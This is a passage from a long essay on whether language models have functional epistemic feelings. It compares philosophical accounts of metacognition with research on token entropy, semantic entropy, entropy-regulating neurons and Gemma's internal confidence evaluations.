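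In her 2016 post, Proust suggests that conscious feelings give people a "common currency" for choosing, with little effort, between the several opportunities they often have at once. The woman, for example, has to weigh the prospect of remembering the name against the awkwardness of a long pause. Proust presents this as a sketch and says that a full argument would need much more. In reply to a comment, she called the question of why these feelings are sometimes conscious difficult and said she was still trying to solve it.

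Both proposals explain why a person benefits from having one evaluation available to many decisions, but neither shows that the evaluation must be felt. An unconscious state that influenced the same range of decisions would also fit Koriat's description of the link, except for the word "conscious".

There is also evidence that people correct themselves without awareness. Proust notes that someone reaching for an object unconsciously adjusts her arm if the object suddenly moves, and that expert typists unconsciously correct their errors. She thinks similar mechanisms help to control thinking. She also reports the neuroscientist Chris Frith's view that most metacognition is unconscious, and that monitoring produces a conscious feeling only when the feeling has a further social use, such as showing others how sure one is. On that view, the woman might need the feeling to tell her friend that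 the name will come to her, but not to keep searching for it.

The typist's corrections are a practised response to one kind of error, and an epistemic feeling does much more than that. They do not show that an unconscious signal could lead someone to guess when a mistake would matter little and look the answer up when it would matter a lot. The rat recordings do not show this either, because they identify neural cues to uncertainty in animals that might also feel uncertain. The split-second choices in the arithmetic experiments by Reder and her colleagues left little time for reflection, but they could still have depended on a brief conscious impression. The evidence therefore supports unconscious monitoring and simple correction more strongly than it supports flexible unconscious control.

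Theories of consciousness do not settle how metacognition relates to conscious experience. *Metacognitive Closure and Consciousness in Large Language Models* (Yoshizawa and Mogi, 2026) describes two broad positions. First-order theorists hold that metacognition is not an inherent part of consciousness, so a creature could have experiences without monitoring them. Higher-order theorists hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject is suitably aware of it. Evidence that a model represents its own states would therefore matter more to a higher-order theorist. But the paper also cites work arguing that most higher-order theorists do not equate metacognition with consciousness.

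Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, which is the functional side of consciousness and includes the ability to report. A model that passed the tests of tracking, control, integration and report would have something close to access consciousness of how reliable its answer is, whether or not it had phenomenal consciousness.

### Three reasons to think a model's signal is different

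A critic may object that an epistemic feeling works because it is experienced. Doubt is unpleasant, which is why a person who doubts her answer checks it. A number inside a model can cause further computation, but no one finds it unpleasant. The critic may add that if function were enough, a thermostat would have a functional feeling of cold.

A functionalist, who identifies mental states by their causes and effects, can reply that the unpleasantness contributes by making the person less likely to accept her answer and more likely to check it, with a stronger effect when her doubt is greater. If a state in a model has the same effects across a similar range of situations, it has the same functional role. A thermostat's reading doesn't have that role, because it controls one switch and concerns the temperature of a room. This reply gives up any claim that the model has a feeling in Arango-Muñoz's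 sense. It would fail if some part of the role required experience, as Proust's common currency might, but the critic would need to show which part.

A separate problem is that language models have no body, and bodily changes seem to be part of how epistemic feelings arise in humans. Arango-Muñoz cites evidence that frowning during a mental task produces a sense of effort, and that a feeling of knowing goes with a relaxed brow. Proust adds that easy processing activates a muscle involved in smiling.

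In Proust's account, the bodily changes matter because they carry the valence and intensity of the feeling. A person who cannot remember last night's dinner may frown, but her feeling is about remembering, and she probably doesn't notice the frown. A functionalist can reply that a pattern of activations could carry the same information. That doesn't answer Dokic, who holds that the feeling is an experience of the body. On his account, a model without a body has no epistemic feelings, however good its signals are. At most it has a signal that correlates with being right, as the diviner's sensation correlates with water.

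Valence is harder to find in a model than intensity. Arango-Muñoz adopts a proposal by the psychologist Charles Carver that positive feelings arise when things go better than some reference rate, negative feelings when they go worse, and none when they go as expected. Suppose that a model usually gives its first choice a probability of 0.90 on questions about capital cities and 0.30 on questions about minor composers. A probability of 0.51 for Vienna would then be low for a capital, although the same number would be unusually high for a composer. To have valence in Carver's sense, the model would have to register how 0.51 compares with what is normal for such a question, and become more inclined to keep or reconsider its answer as a result. A raw token probability does not include that comparison, although later layers could in principle compute it.

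Human epistemic feelings may not always have a clear valence. Stepper and Strack call feelings such as effort and familiarity "cold", meaning not especially pleasant or unpleasant. Proust replies that people come to like things they have seen repeatedly, which suggests that ease of processing is mildly pleasant. She thinks a feeling becomes intense when progress is much faster or slower than expected, so a beginner who improves quickly may feel better about a task than an expert who performs as well as usual. If Stepper and Strack are right, requiring valence would exclude some human feelings that most researchers count as epistemic, whereas on Proust's view a faint valence is enough.

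The hardest objection to answer is that a model has nothing at stake when it names the wrong town, whereas a person who wrongly trusts her memory may miss a train or offend a friend. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian describe cognition as a way for agents to survive and meet their needs in an uncertain world, and they explain metacognition by analogy with cognition.

A functionalist can point out that people also have epistemic feelings about trivial things, such as strings of consonants they memorize in a laboratory. The standard for success then comes from the person's goal of remembering, not from her survival. Training that rewards correct answers might give a model a comparable standard. But that standard may belong only to the people who trained the model, just as a clock's accuracy matters to its owner and not to the clock. People also weigh epistemic goals against hunger, boredom and the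 wish to get home, whereas a model may have only the penalties set by its training and instructions. Experiments can test whether a model responds to those penalties, for example by abstaining more often when the penalty for errors is higher, but such a response wouldn't show that the outcome matters to the model.

In the table below, "usual" means epistemic feelings normally have the feature, but a particular feeling or creature may lack it. "In function" means the state must play the relevant role but need not represent that role or feel like anything in that respect. A dash means the argument above does not depend on the feature. The last row gives the requirements for a functional epistemic feeling.

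| Account | Tracking | Control | Integration | Report | Valence | Self-directed content | Phenomenal character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arango-Muñoz | Usual | Yes | Usual | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proust | Usual | Yes | Usual | No | Yes | In function | Yes |
| Dokic | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Yes | No, about the body | Yes |
| Greely | Usual | – | – | – | – | Yes, if metacognitive | Yes |
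| Carruthers | – | Yes | – | – | – | No | – |
| Functional epistemic feeling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In function | In function | No |

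## Token entropy and semantic entropy

An uncertainty signal can be a functional epistemic feeling only if the model has access to it. Researchers calculate token entropy and semantic entropy, the two best-known measures of a language model's uncertainty, and either could predict errors well even if the model had no access to it.

### Spread over tokens

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If token i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

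H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Token entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum of log₂ n when n tokens are equally likely. For the composer's home town, the probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 give 1.47 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options. If Vienna had received 99 percent and the other two cities half a percent each, the entropy would have been 0.09 bits.

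For a longer answer, researchers can average the entropy over all its tokens, but the average may hide high entropy at the token that matters. If an answer has twenty tokens and only the one naming the city has any entropy, 1.47 bits at that token becomes an average of 0.07 bits per token.

Token entropy also mixes uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to say it. A model that is certain about the capital of France could still have high entropy at the first token, because its answer might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". This problem may be worse in some languages. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested models on an Arabic version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that target common misconceptions. In most of the models, the entropy of false answers overlapped heavily with that of sound ones. The paper suggests that high entropy in Arabic may partly reflect the language's variability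 and complex word forms.

### Spread over meanings

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to separate meaning from wording. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the procedure in three steps:

1. A program asks the model the same question several times, typically ten, and samples an answer each time.
2. A second model, which judges whether one sentence entails another, compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. One direction isn't enough, because "he was born in Vienna" entails "he was born in Austria" but not the reverse.
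3. The program calculates the entropy over the groups.

To write this as a formula, let x be the question and s an answer made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ. The probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a group C is the sum over the answers in it:

p(s | x) = Π p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, x)

p(C | x) = Σ p(s | x), for all s in C

H_SE = −Σ p(C | x) log₂ p(C | x), over all groups C

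Researchers cannot list every answer a model might give, so they estimate these probabilities from the sample. The simplest estimate is the share of sampled answers in each group.

Suppose a model answers a question about where a painter died with "Paris", "In Paris", "It was Paris", "Rome" and "He died in Rome". All five strings are different, so each has a share of 0.2, and the entropy over strings is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But three answers mean Paris and two mean Rome, so the semantic entropy is

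−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

If all five answers had meant Paris, the entropy over strings would still have been 2.32 bits, but the semantic entropy would have been zero.

An estimate of semantic entropy from five answers is coarse because it can take only seven values. It also often misses low uncertainty. A model that names one city 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of naming the first city in all five answers, which gives an estimated semantic entropy of zero.

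The result also depends on the sampling temperature, a number the researcher chooses. The program divides every logit by this number before applying the softmax function. Kossen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, another common choice, the probabilities for Vienna, Prague and Graz become 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and their entropy falls from 1.47 to 1.37 bits, even though the model and the question are the same.

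### Who has the signal

In each of the five runs, the model produces one answer and has no access to the other four. This is like asking a woman the same question five times and erasing her memory after each answer. How often her answers changed might predict her mistakes very well, but she wouldn't know they had changed. In Koriat's self-consistency model, by contrast, the sampling happens within a single attempt to answer.

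Researchers sometimes call semantic entropy "internal". *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 30 models stated with measures of their internal confidence. For open-ended questions, the internal measure was semantic entropy, computed from five sampled answers using a separate entailment model. This is a reasonable way to test whether stated confidence matches the model's overall behaviour. But when the two differ, the model may not have misreported anything, because the run in which it stated its confidence may have contained no information about how much the sampled answers varied in meaning.

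Researchers can give the model this information by putting several sampled answers into its prompt or by training it to state its semantic entropy. More often, a program outside the model uses the semantic entropy. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) describes a program that takes five answers from a small model and passes the question to a larger one when their semantic entropy is above a threshold. With the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 as the small model and Phi-3.5-mini as the larger one, this raised accuracy on a set of school science questions from 15 to 65 percent. The test used only a few dozen questions, and much of the gain came from the larger model's ability. The program, rather than SmolLM2, controlled when a question went to the larger model.

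Token entropy is closer than semantic entropy to what the model has, because a single run produces the probabilities it is calculated from. But the model doesn't have to calculate that entropy. Later positions can use only the chosen token and the activations up to the input of the last layer, not the probabilities. If the model uses its own uncertainty later in the answer, it has to get it from those activations.

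The two measures are also closely related. When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, grouping by meaning changes nothing, so the true semantic entropy equals the token entropy at that step. For longer answers, the entropy over strings equals the sum of the token entropies at each step, averaged over possible answers. Semantic entropy cannot exceed this, because grouping by meaning only merges answers.

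This makes one of Mudgal's results hard to interpret. He reports that average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, whether answers were right or wrong, and concludes that token entropy is "blind" in small models. In one of his examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. If the model had put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on "D", the five samples would almost always have agreed. The entropy figures may not reflect the token that decided the answer. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the result is weak evidence that small models' token probabilities contain no sign of their uncertainty.

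### Predicting the spread from one run

Kossen and colleagues tested whether a model's activations during a single run can predict how much its answers would vary across many runs. For each question, they had the model write its most likely answer and saved its activations. They then sampled ten more answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the activations at one layer and one token position.

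On short answers from Llama-2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, the probes had AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of the answer. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, which is also when a person has a feeling of knowing.

But at the last token of the question, a model is about to choose the first token of its answer. If the answer will be "Vienna" or "Prague", a probe could succeed just by detecting how widely the model spreads its probability over first tokens. Full sentences are a better test because they often begin with the same word whatever the answer is. The probes still worked when Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B answered in full sentences, and they did best at middle layers more often than with short answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the later layers are used mostly to predict the next token, which in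 a sentence often depends more on grammar than on the answer. So the activations seem to contain information about the spread of meanings that the next token's probabilities alone would not provide.

The probes for Llama-2-7B did very well on one set of biomedical questions, even in early layers. Many of those questions have yes-or-no answers, which allow few meanings and so tend to have low semantic entropy. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the type of question, without detecting any uncertainty about the answer.

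To check for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although the researchers had trained it only on questions without passages, so it responds to more than the question. It might still be responding to the presence of any passage. Testing it with passages of similar length that don't contain the answer would help rule this out.

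The probes also helped to detect wrong answers. They did about as well as probes trained directly on whether answers were right when tested on familiar datasets, and better on datasets that were not in their training data. In the three models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, the advantage on unfamiliar datasets ranged from 7.7 to 10.5 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). Kossen and colleagues think this advantage arises because semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world, so a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics are difficult in a particular dataset. Sampling ten answers and computing their semantic entropy still worked better than either kind of probe.

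These results are good evidence that a single run contains information about the spread of answers. But Kossen and colleagues changed only the model's input, not its activations, so they did not test whether the model uses this information.

### Neurons that regulate entropy

Other researchers have found parts of a model that do change its entropy. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which are in the last layer. These neurons have large output weights, so they add a lot to the residual stream, but almost entirely in directions that have hardly any effect on the logits.

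Stolfo and colleagues showed that these neurons work through layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. When an entropy neuron makes the vector larger in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits, the division shrinks the vector's other components, including those that favour one token over another. The logits move closer together, much as they would at a higher temperature. For example, if the neuron halved the logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 for Vienna, Prague and Graz, their probabilities would change from 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 to 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. The entropy would rise from 1.47 to 1.56 bits, but Vienna would still be the most likely token.

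To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation, once with the rescaling free to change and once with it held constant. For randomly chosen neurons, holding the rescaling constant made no significant difference. For entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it removed much of the effect of fixing the neuron. They found similar neurons in other models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. They also found neurons that move the output towards or away from each token's general frequency in the training text, which is a sensible fallback when a model has little other information.

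One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly worsened the model's predictions when they were right and prevented very large penalties when they were confidently wrong. The neuron also became more active on repeated text, which researchers tested by repeating 100-token passages so that the second half of each text was easy to predict. Holding the neuron at its average level from the first half reduced entropy in the second half by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming too sure. When the researchers disabled three attention heads that detect repetition, the neuron's activity fell almost to its level on new text.

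The model therefore has a mechanism that lowers confidence when it detects a particular situation. But in this experiment the mechanism detects repetition, not the chance of being wrong, and it only flattens the probabilities.

### Wider sampling without doubt

Flattening a model's probabilities makes its sampled answers more varied, but it doesn't by itself give the model a reason to check its answer or look something up. Similarly, a darts player's shaking hand scatters her darts more widely. If she notices the shaking, she can also wait, step closer or refuse a bet.

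Entropy neurons can do little more than this because they are in the last layer. Only the final rescaling and the logit calculation come after them, and no later position can use what they add to the residual stream. They can influence the rest of the answer only by affecting which token is chosen. Under greedy decoding, even this influence largely disappears, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change which token has the highest logit.

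Flattening the output distribution can still make a model seem doubtful. Suppose a model is choosing between "Vienna", with a logit of 4, and "I'm", the start of "I'm not sure", with a logit of 1. It will choose "I'm" about 5 percent of the time. If an entropy neuron halves both logits, this rises to 18 percent. The model now abstains more often, although nothing in it has used the entropy to decide whether to abstain. An experimenter who finds that a model abstains more when its entropy is high therefore needs to rule out this explanation. One way is to use greedy decoding. Another is to change the suspected signal while holding the probabilities of the possible answers fixed, and check whether the model's choice to abstain or search still changes.

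Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that entropy neurons can sometimes change which answer a model gives. They gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and replaced the activations of entropy neurons with averages. When Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, had originally given neither the learned answer nor the one in the text, it switched to copying the text in 2.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent when they replaced random neurons. When it had originally given the learned answer, it switched in only 0.4 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons.

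The experiment used greedy decoding, so wider sampling cannot explain the switches, and the neurons must have some effect besides shrinking all the logits equally. The switches are a first hint that these neurons influence how much a model relies on its own knowledge. But the effect is small, and in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B it differed less from the effect of random neurons. The experiment also does not show that any part of the model used entropy to determine which source the model relied on.

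### Consistent mistakes

Semantic entropy can only detect mistakes that vary from one sample to the next. Mudgal found that Gemma3-1B had almost no semantic entropy on any of his five datasets, although it got between 35 and 60 percent of the questions wrong. It kept giving the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy was too low for his program to pass the questions on.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found the same problem on TruthfulQA. They measured how well several signals separated right answers from wrong ones, including a linear probe that they trained on the correct labels. These are the AUROCs for four models:

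| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

In a separate analysis, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. It averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, both close to zero, so the answers hardly varied in either case. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained to predict semantic entropy also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones here, as one would expect if semantic entropy itself differs so little between them.

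The comparison favours the correctness probes in several ways. They were trained on labelled answers to similar questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no labels. They also had an easier task. Cho and colleagues gave the models right and wrong answers to read and applied the probes to the finished text. Semantic entropy is calculated from a set of answers that the model generates itself. It describes the whole set, so it cannot show which of two answers to the same question is right. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on most other datasets, which suggests that they had not learned a general signal of correctness.

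Output measures can do much better on ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues tested P(True), the probability that a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. On three standard datasets, P(True) for Qwen2-7B had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a classifier that used the model's activations. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC fell to 0.48. They didn't repeat this comparison with semantic entropy, but the result suggests that the choice of questions explains much of the gap between output measures and activation-based classifiers.

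The probes' success on TruthfulQA still shows that activations can distinguish a true answer from a popular false one, even when the model's own answers hardly vary. The model may have some information that the popular answer is wrong but not use it when answering. Alternatively, the probe may have learned from its labels what misconceptions tend to sound like. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as the main cue, and their probe also worked on reworded answers, but it could still be detecting a general resemblance to a myth.

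People make confident shared mistakes too. Cho and colleagues think models inherit the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets. If most of what a model learned about Australian cities points to Sydney as the capital, its sampled answers will agree on Sydney, just as the considerations a person draws on would in Koriat's theory.

The similarity is limited. Semantic entropy was nearly useless for detecting wrong answers on TruthfulQA, but it was still slightly higher for them, whereas people's confidence on Koriat's misleading word pairs was higher when they were wrong. Cho and colleagues also didn't test people on the same questions.

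## Whether models evaluate an answer separately from producing it

To detect a mistake it makes consistently, a model would have to evaluate its answer by some means other than the preference that produced it. Cho and colleagues used labels to train probes that could often detect such mistakes, so the probes' success doesn't show whether models make such evaluations themselves.

### Asking a model about its own answer

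The simplest test is to ask a model whether its own answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. A model answered a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. In a new prompt, the researchers then gave it the question with a "proposed answer" and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to (A). Cho and colleagues later tested a version of this measure.

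The largest model could pick out many of its wrong answers. On trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and programming, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall, and this gap was wider for larger models. But P(True) depended heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, it mostly stayed close to 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved its calibration much more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

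Models of every size were also better at judging the answers of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Either explanation would make sense if judging and answering use much the same information, because whatever led the model to a wrong answer would also make that answer look right.

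Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models can reject every answer they are offered. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a model only has to work out which option is best. The experiment replaced the last option with "none of the above", so the model sometimes had to recognise that all the other options were wrong. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not help.

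The model evaluated its own short answers better when the prompt also included five answers it had sampled for the same question, to show how much they agreed. The improvement was smaller for programs and for worked solutions to maths problems.

Kadavath and colleagues regarded P(True) as a judgement about the world, since it concerns whether an answer is true. To study what a model knows about itself, they trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Like a feeling of knowing, this estimate comes before the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and trained an extra output to predict how many would be right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on story completion and 0.624 on maths word problems. Training on several other tasks raised the figure for word problems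 to 0.752.

These results don't show whether the model evaluates an answer separately from producing it. A model that gave "George Washington" a probability of 0.95 could report a high P(True) by reusing whatever made that answer likely. To distinguish a separate evaluation from this kind of reuse, researchers need to know how the results would differ.

### Three models of confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked this out for human decisions. Suppose a woman watches moving dots and has to say whether they are drifting left or right. Let d be the true direction, with −1 for left and +1 for right. She receives a noisy sample of evidence, X_act, from a normal distribution with mean d and variance σ². Her answer a is "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. Her confidence z is the probability that her answer matches the true direction:

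z = P(a = d | evidence, a)

In a first-order model, the evidence behind her confidence is the evidence behind her answer. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

z = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_act|/σ²))

This can never fall below 0.5. If her evidence had favoured left, she would have answered "left".

In a postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after she answers, so her confidence depends on the total:

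X_conf = X_act + X_new

If the total favours left but she has already said "right", her confidence falls below 0.5, which means she has detected an error.

In a second-order model, the evaluation has a sample of its own, X_conf, and no direct access to X_act. It has to work out how good the decision was from this sample and from the answer, much as she would judge another person's answer:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(X_conf | d) · P(a | X_conf, d)

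The last term is the probability that she would give this answer if the direction were d. It depends on how noisy the two samples are and on the correlation ρ between them. If ρ is 1 and the samples are equally noisy, they are identical, and the second-order model becomes a first-order one.

For example, suppose the dots are moving left, both samples have a variance of 1, and ρ is 0. The decision evidence is 0.3, so she wrongly answers "right". In the first-order model, her confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or 0.65.

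If the evaluation evidence is −1.5, that evidence alone gives odds of e^(−3), or 0.05 to 1, that the dots are moving right. But her answer is also evidence. She would say "right" 84 percent of the time if the dots were moving right and 16 percent of the time if they were moving left, a ratio of 5.3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.26 to 1, which is a confidence of about 0.21 in her answer, so she now thinks she probably made a mistake.

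If −1.5 had instead been new evidence in the postdecisional model, the total would have been −1.2 and her confidence 0.08. This is lower than her confidence in the second-order model because the postdecisional model includes the weakness of the evidence behind her decision. The second-order evaluation includes her answer but not the strength of the evidence that led to it, so it treats the answer as about as reliable as her answers usually are.

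A second-order system can still miss many errors. With the numbers in this example, the system rejects an answer only when the evaluation evidence against it exceeds 0.83. It therefore rejects 57 percent of wrong answers and 3 percent of right ones. It catches fewer errors as ρ approaches 1.

Fleming and Daw leave open whether the second sample comes from a parallel pathway in the brain, the same neural activity at a later time, or a noisy copy of the decision evidence. A second-order evaluation in their sense therefore doesn't need a dedicated error detector. In a language model, a later token position that imperfectly recovered the original preference might be enough.

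Both of the richer models allow for error detection, so detecting errors cannot show which model is right. Only the second-order model predicts that giving an answer will itself affect confidence. Fleming and Daw point to an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Their confidence ratings distinguished right judgements from wrong ones better when they gave the ratings after judging than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar improvement in two further experiments.

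### A stored evaluation in Gemma

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, Google DeepMind researchers looked inside a language model for an evaluation separate from producing the answer. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. After Gemma answered a question, a new prompt showed it the question and its answer, followed by a line break, and then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

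Gemma computes its activations at the line break, which is the post-answer position, before it processes the request for a confidence rating. The prompt may still have hinted at this request, because it began with a statement that Gemma would be shown an answer it had given before.

The researchers built a steering vector from questions Gemma had answered correctly. They took Gemma's average activations for 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted those for 25 it had rated "No chance". Adding this vector at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon of the prompt, where Gemma is about to state its confidence, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

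Steering shows that activations at the line break can affect the rating, but not that they normally do. The researchers therefore used activation patching, which removes and then restores information. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which reduced Gemma's confidence to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone, one layer at a time. This recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence at layer 25, while restoring the next token recovered none.

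The recovery was only partial, perhaps because the rest of the network was still processing a scrambled answer, or because the line break is only one of several places where Gemma stores information about its confidence.

The activations at the line break might also store the answer itself, and Gemma could compute its confidence from that later. To test this, the researchers swapped activations between questions. Replacing a high-confidence answer's activations with a low-confidence answer's lowered Gemma's confidence rating, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had much smaller effects. The activations at the line break therefore carry information about confidence that applies across questions.

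The researchers blocked attention between particular positions to trace how this information travels. They did this with a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Connection blocked | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the final colon to the token after the line break (control) | About 10% | – |
| From the final colon to the question and answer | About 10% | – |
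| From the final colon to the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From the line break to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

Gemma seems to gather information from the answer at the line break and retrieve it later at the final colon. If it worked out its confidence only when asked, blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer should have disrupted its stated confidence more than the control did, but it didn't.

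In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the line break from the final colon, and blocking the direct connection between them had no effect, but the tokens in between may have passed the information on. When the researchers stopped every later position from attending to the last token of the answer, 50 percent of ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 20 percent changed. The line break is therefore an important route but probably not the only one.

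### More than a readout of token probabilities

The stored evaluation could still be a record of how probable the answer's tokens were. To check, the researchers summarised the log-probabilities of each answer in six ways, including their mean, minimum and first-token value. Together, the six measures explained 10 percent of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38 percent.

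Ten percent is low, but no measure could be expected to explain all the variance. Gemma's ratings of the same answers under two versions of the prompt correlated at 0.63, so one set of ratings explained only 40 percent of the variance in the other. The comparison also favours the activations, because they contain thousands of numbers, while the log-probability measures contain only six.

The difference doesn't make the evaluation more accurate, either. Log-probabilities again separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than Gemma's stated confidence did. Gemma's evaluation contains some information that the log-probabilities lack, but it also misses some that they contain.

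The researchers also intervened at the token just before the answer. Activations there directly produce the probabilities for the answer's first token, so if stated confidence were a readout of those probabilities, changing these activations should affect it. Steering, patching and averaging them had no effect on Gemma's ratings. A regression on these activations explained about 20 percent of the variance in confidence, while the same regression at the line break explained about 75 percent. (This is more than the 10 and 38 percent above combined, perhaps because the two analyses fitted their regressions differently.)

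This is good evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which Gemma carries the original probability forward and reports it. But changing one position may have no effect if the same information is available elsewhere.

This seems to have happened in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping activations at the line break worked in Magistral as they had in Gemma. Replacing them with an average disrupted Gemma's ratings somewhat but had no effect on Magistral's. Information about Magistral's confidence built up as it reasoned, and a probe could read it about as well at the last token of the reasoning as at the line break. Magistral could therefore have used the information from the reasoning instead. It also chose "Almost certain" about 92 percent of the time, which left few low ratings to study.

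The main pattern also appeared in Gemma on maths problems and multiple-choice exam questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, where steering had a weaker effect. The researchers tried confidence scales in both words and numbers, but did not test small wording changes or instructions to sound more or less confident.

### Gemma's verdicts on its wrong answers

A separate evaluation is most useful if it can disagree with the answer. Kumaran and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the confidence experiments, used trivia questions to test whether this happens. They had Gemma give a short answer and rate its confidence. In a second prompt, they showed it the answer and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. In a third, they asked what it now believed the correct answer to be.

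Gemma approved 98 percent of its right answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones, so it caught only about a third of its mistakes.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested which signals predicted Gemma's verdict on wrong answers only. The AUROC is the probability that a wrong answer Gemma approved scored higher on the signal than a wrong answer it rejected. It was 0.481 for the answer's log-probability, which is no better than chance, and 0.737 for the confidence Gemma had stated earlier. A second analysis in the paper supports the same conclusion, with AUROCs of 0.530 and 0.703. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.534 and 0.655.

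The result was weaker on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where Gemma's stated confidence predicted its verdicts on wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.567.

The moving-dots example shows why a result near 0.5 for log-probabilities is informative. In a first-order system, errors based on weak evidence should raise the most doubt. The same is true in the postdecisional model, because the total still includes the original evidence. But if the evaluation uses an independent sample, the strength of the original evidence doesn't affect which errors it catches. Gemma's verdicts on trivia look like this last case, provided that log-probability is a good measure of how strongly Gemma favoured its answer.

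A probe at the line break predicted Gemma's verdicts on wrong answers much better than its stated confidence did. The probe's AUROC was 0.958 in the main analysis and 0.892 in another. The line break comes before the request to check the answer, so Gemma's verdict was largely determined before that request.

Kumaran and colleagues used patching to show that this information can affect the verdict. They measured error detection with d′, which is zero when verdicts are unrelated to correctness and rises as they better separate right answers from wrong ones. Scrambling the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74 percent of the loss.

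Yet Gemma did not need the line break to detect errors. Replacing the activations there with an average changed almost nothing, whereas doing the same at the last token of the answer in early and middle layers destroyed error detection. At layer 27, replacing the activations at the last answer token alone left a d′ of 0.82, and replacing those at the line break as well reduced it to 0.31. The two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the evaluation. The effect of replacing activations at the last answer token is harder to interpret, because this may also remove the answer that Gemma is supposed to evaluate. Qwen showed the same pattern.

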